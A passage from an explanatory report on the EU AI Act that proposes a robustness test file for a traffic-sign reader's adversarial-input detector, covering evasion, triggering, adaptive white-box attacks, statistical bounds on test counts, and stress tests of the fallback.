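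Publication alone won't create a presumption of compliance either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether a standard reflects the law and then has its reference published in the Official Journal. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's site on standards, lists EN 18286, the quality management standard for the Act, as published and prEN 18282 as still under development. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 takes legal effect. A provider that follows EN 18286 still won't know from it how many altered inputs its detector may accept.

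### A proposed test file for the traffic-sign reader

The Act requires technical documentation with signed and dated test reports, but it doesn't prescribe the tests proposed below. A road authority's supplier could use the file under Article 15 from December 2027. A carmaker could use it voluntarily, or under vehicle law if the Commission adopts similar rules.

| Part of the file | What the provider records | Provision it supports |
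|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | Share of real signs rejected and of other objects accepted | 15(1), 15(4) |
| Evasion | Share of altered objects accepted, and the label each one receives | 15(5) |
| Triggering | Share of previously accepted signs rejected after alteration | 15(5) |
| Adaptive attack | Both success rates against an attacker who knows the whole defence | 15(5), Article 8 |
| Fallback under load | Number of rejections the fallback can handle, and the delay beyond that | 15(4), Article 14 |

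The provider would first write down which inputs count as familiar, including whether a sign with a small sticker or a faint pixel pattern still does, because otherwise nobody can tell which rejections are errors. The provider would also set the pass marks at this point, as Article 9 requires.

Next, it would choose a threshold on unaltered signs and keep it fixed for every later test. AUROC and FPR95 would not be enough, because neither measures performance at the product's threshold. If the detector accepts 9,500 of 10,000 real signs, the triggering test should start from those 9,500. Including the 500 it already rejects would overstate the attack's success.

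Evasion and triggering need separate tests, because training against one can leave a detector open to the other. The provider could alter the camera image before the software resizes it, testing several limits on how much each pixel can change, such as 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. These tests measure how easily small changes move the detector's score. They don't cover physical changes someone could make at the roadside, so the file should also include tests of printed stickers on real signs and mailboxes, photographed at different distances and in different weather.

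The number of tests limits what the provider can claim. If none of $n$ independently chosen signs yields to an attack, the provider can be 95% confident that the attack's true success rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about 5% for 59 signs and about 1% for 299. It applies only to the attack tested, on signs of the same kind, and a stronger attack could succeed more often.

For this reason, the adaptive test should count the most. The attacker should know the weights, the threshold and every step of the defence, including any random noise or tamper alarm. They should start from the standard attack's best pattern and replace it only if the adaptive attack finds a better one. The provider would record the number of steps, restarts and queries, and preferably hire a tester who didn't build the detector. A separate test with limited queries could then show how much protection secrecy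 adds, but it wouldn't replace the white-box result.

The last test concerns the fallback. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress tests and controlled fault injection among the methods for checking Article 15. For the sign reader, the provider could inject rejections into a realistic trial until the remote operators or drivers can't keep up. Some should be injected at the same time, because one altered sign can affect every car that passes it. If 2,000 cars pass a sign each day and its pattern triggers the detector on 30% of passes, that sign causes 600 requests for help a day. If the fallback is a sudden stop, the provider should instead test whether a single rejection is dangerous.

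The provider would repeat the tests after any change to the network, the camera, the threshold or the fallback. In use, the system should log the image, the score and the threshold for every rejected input and for a sample of accepted ones. If investigators find an adversarial pattern in these logs, the provider can add it to the next round of tests.
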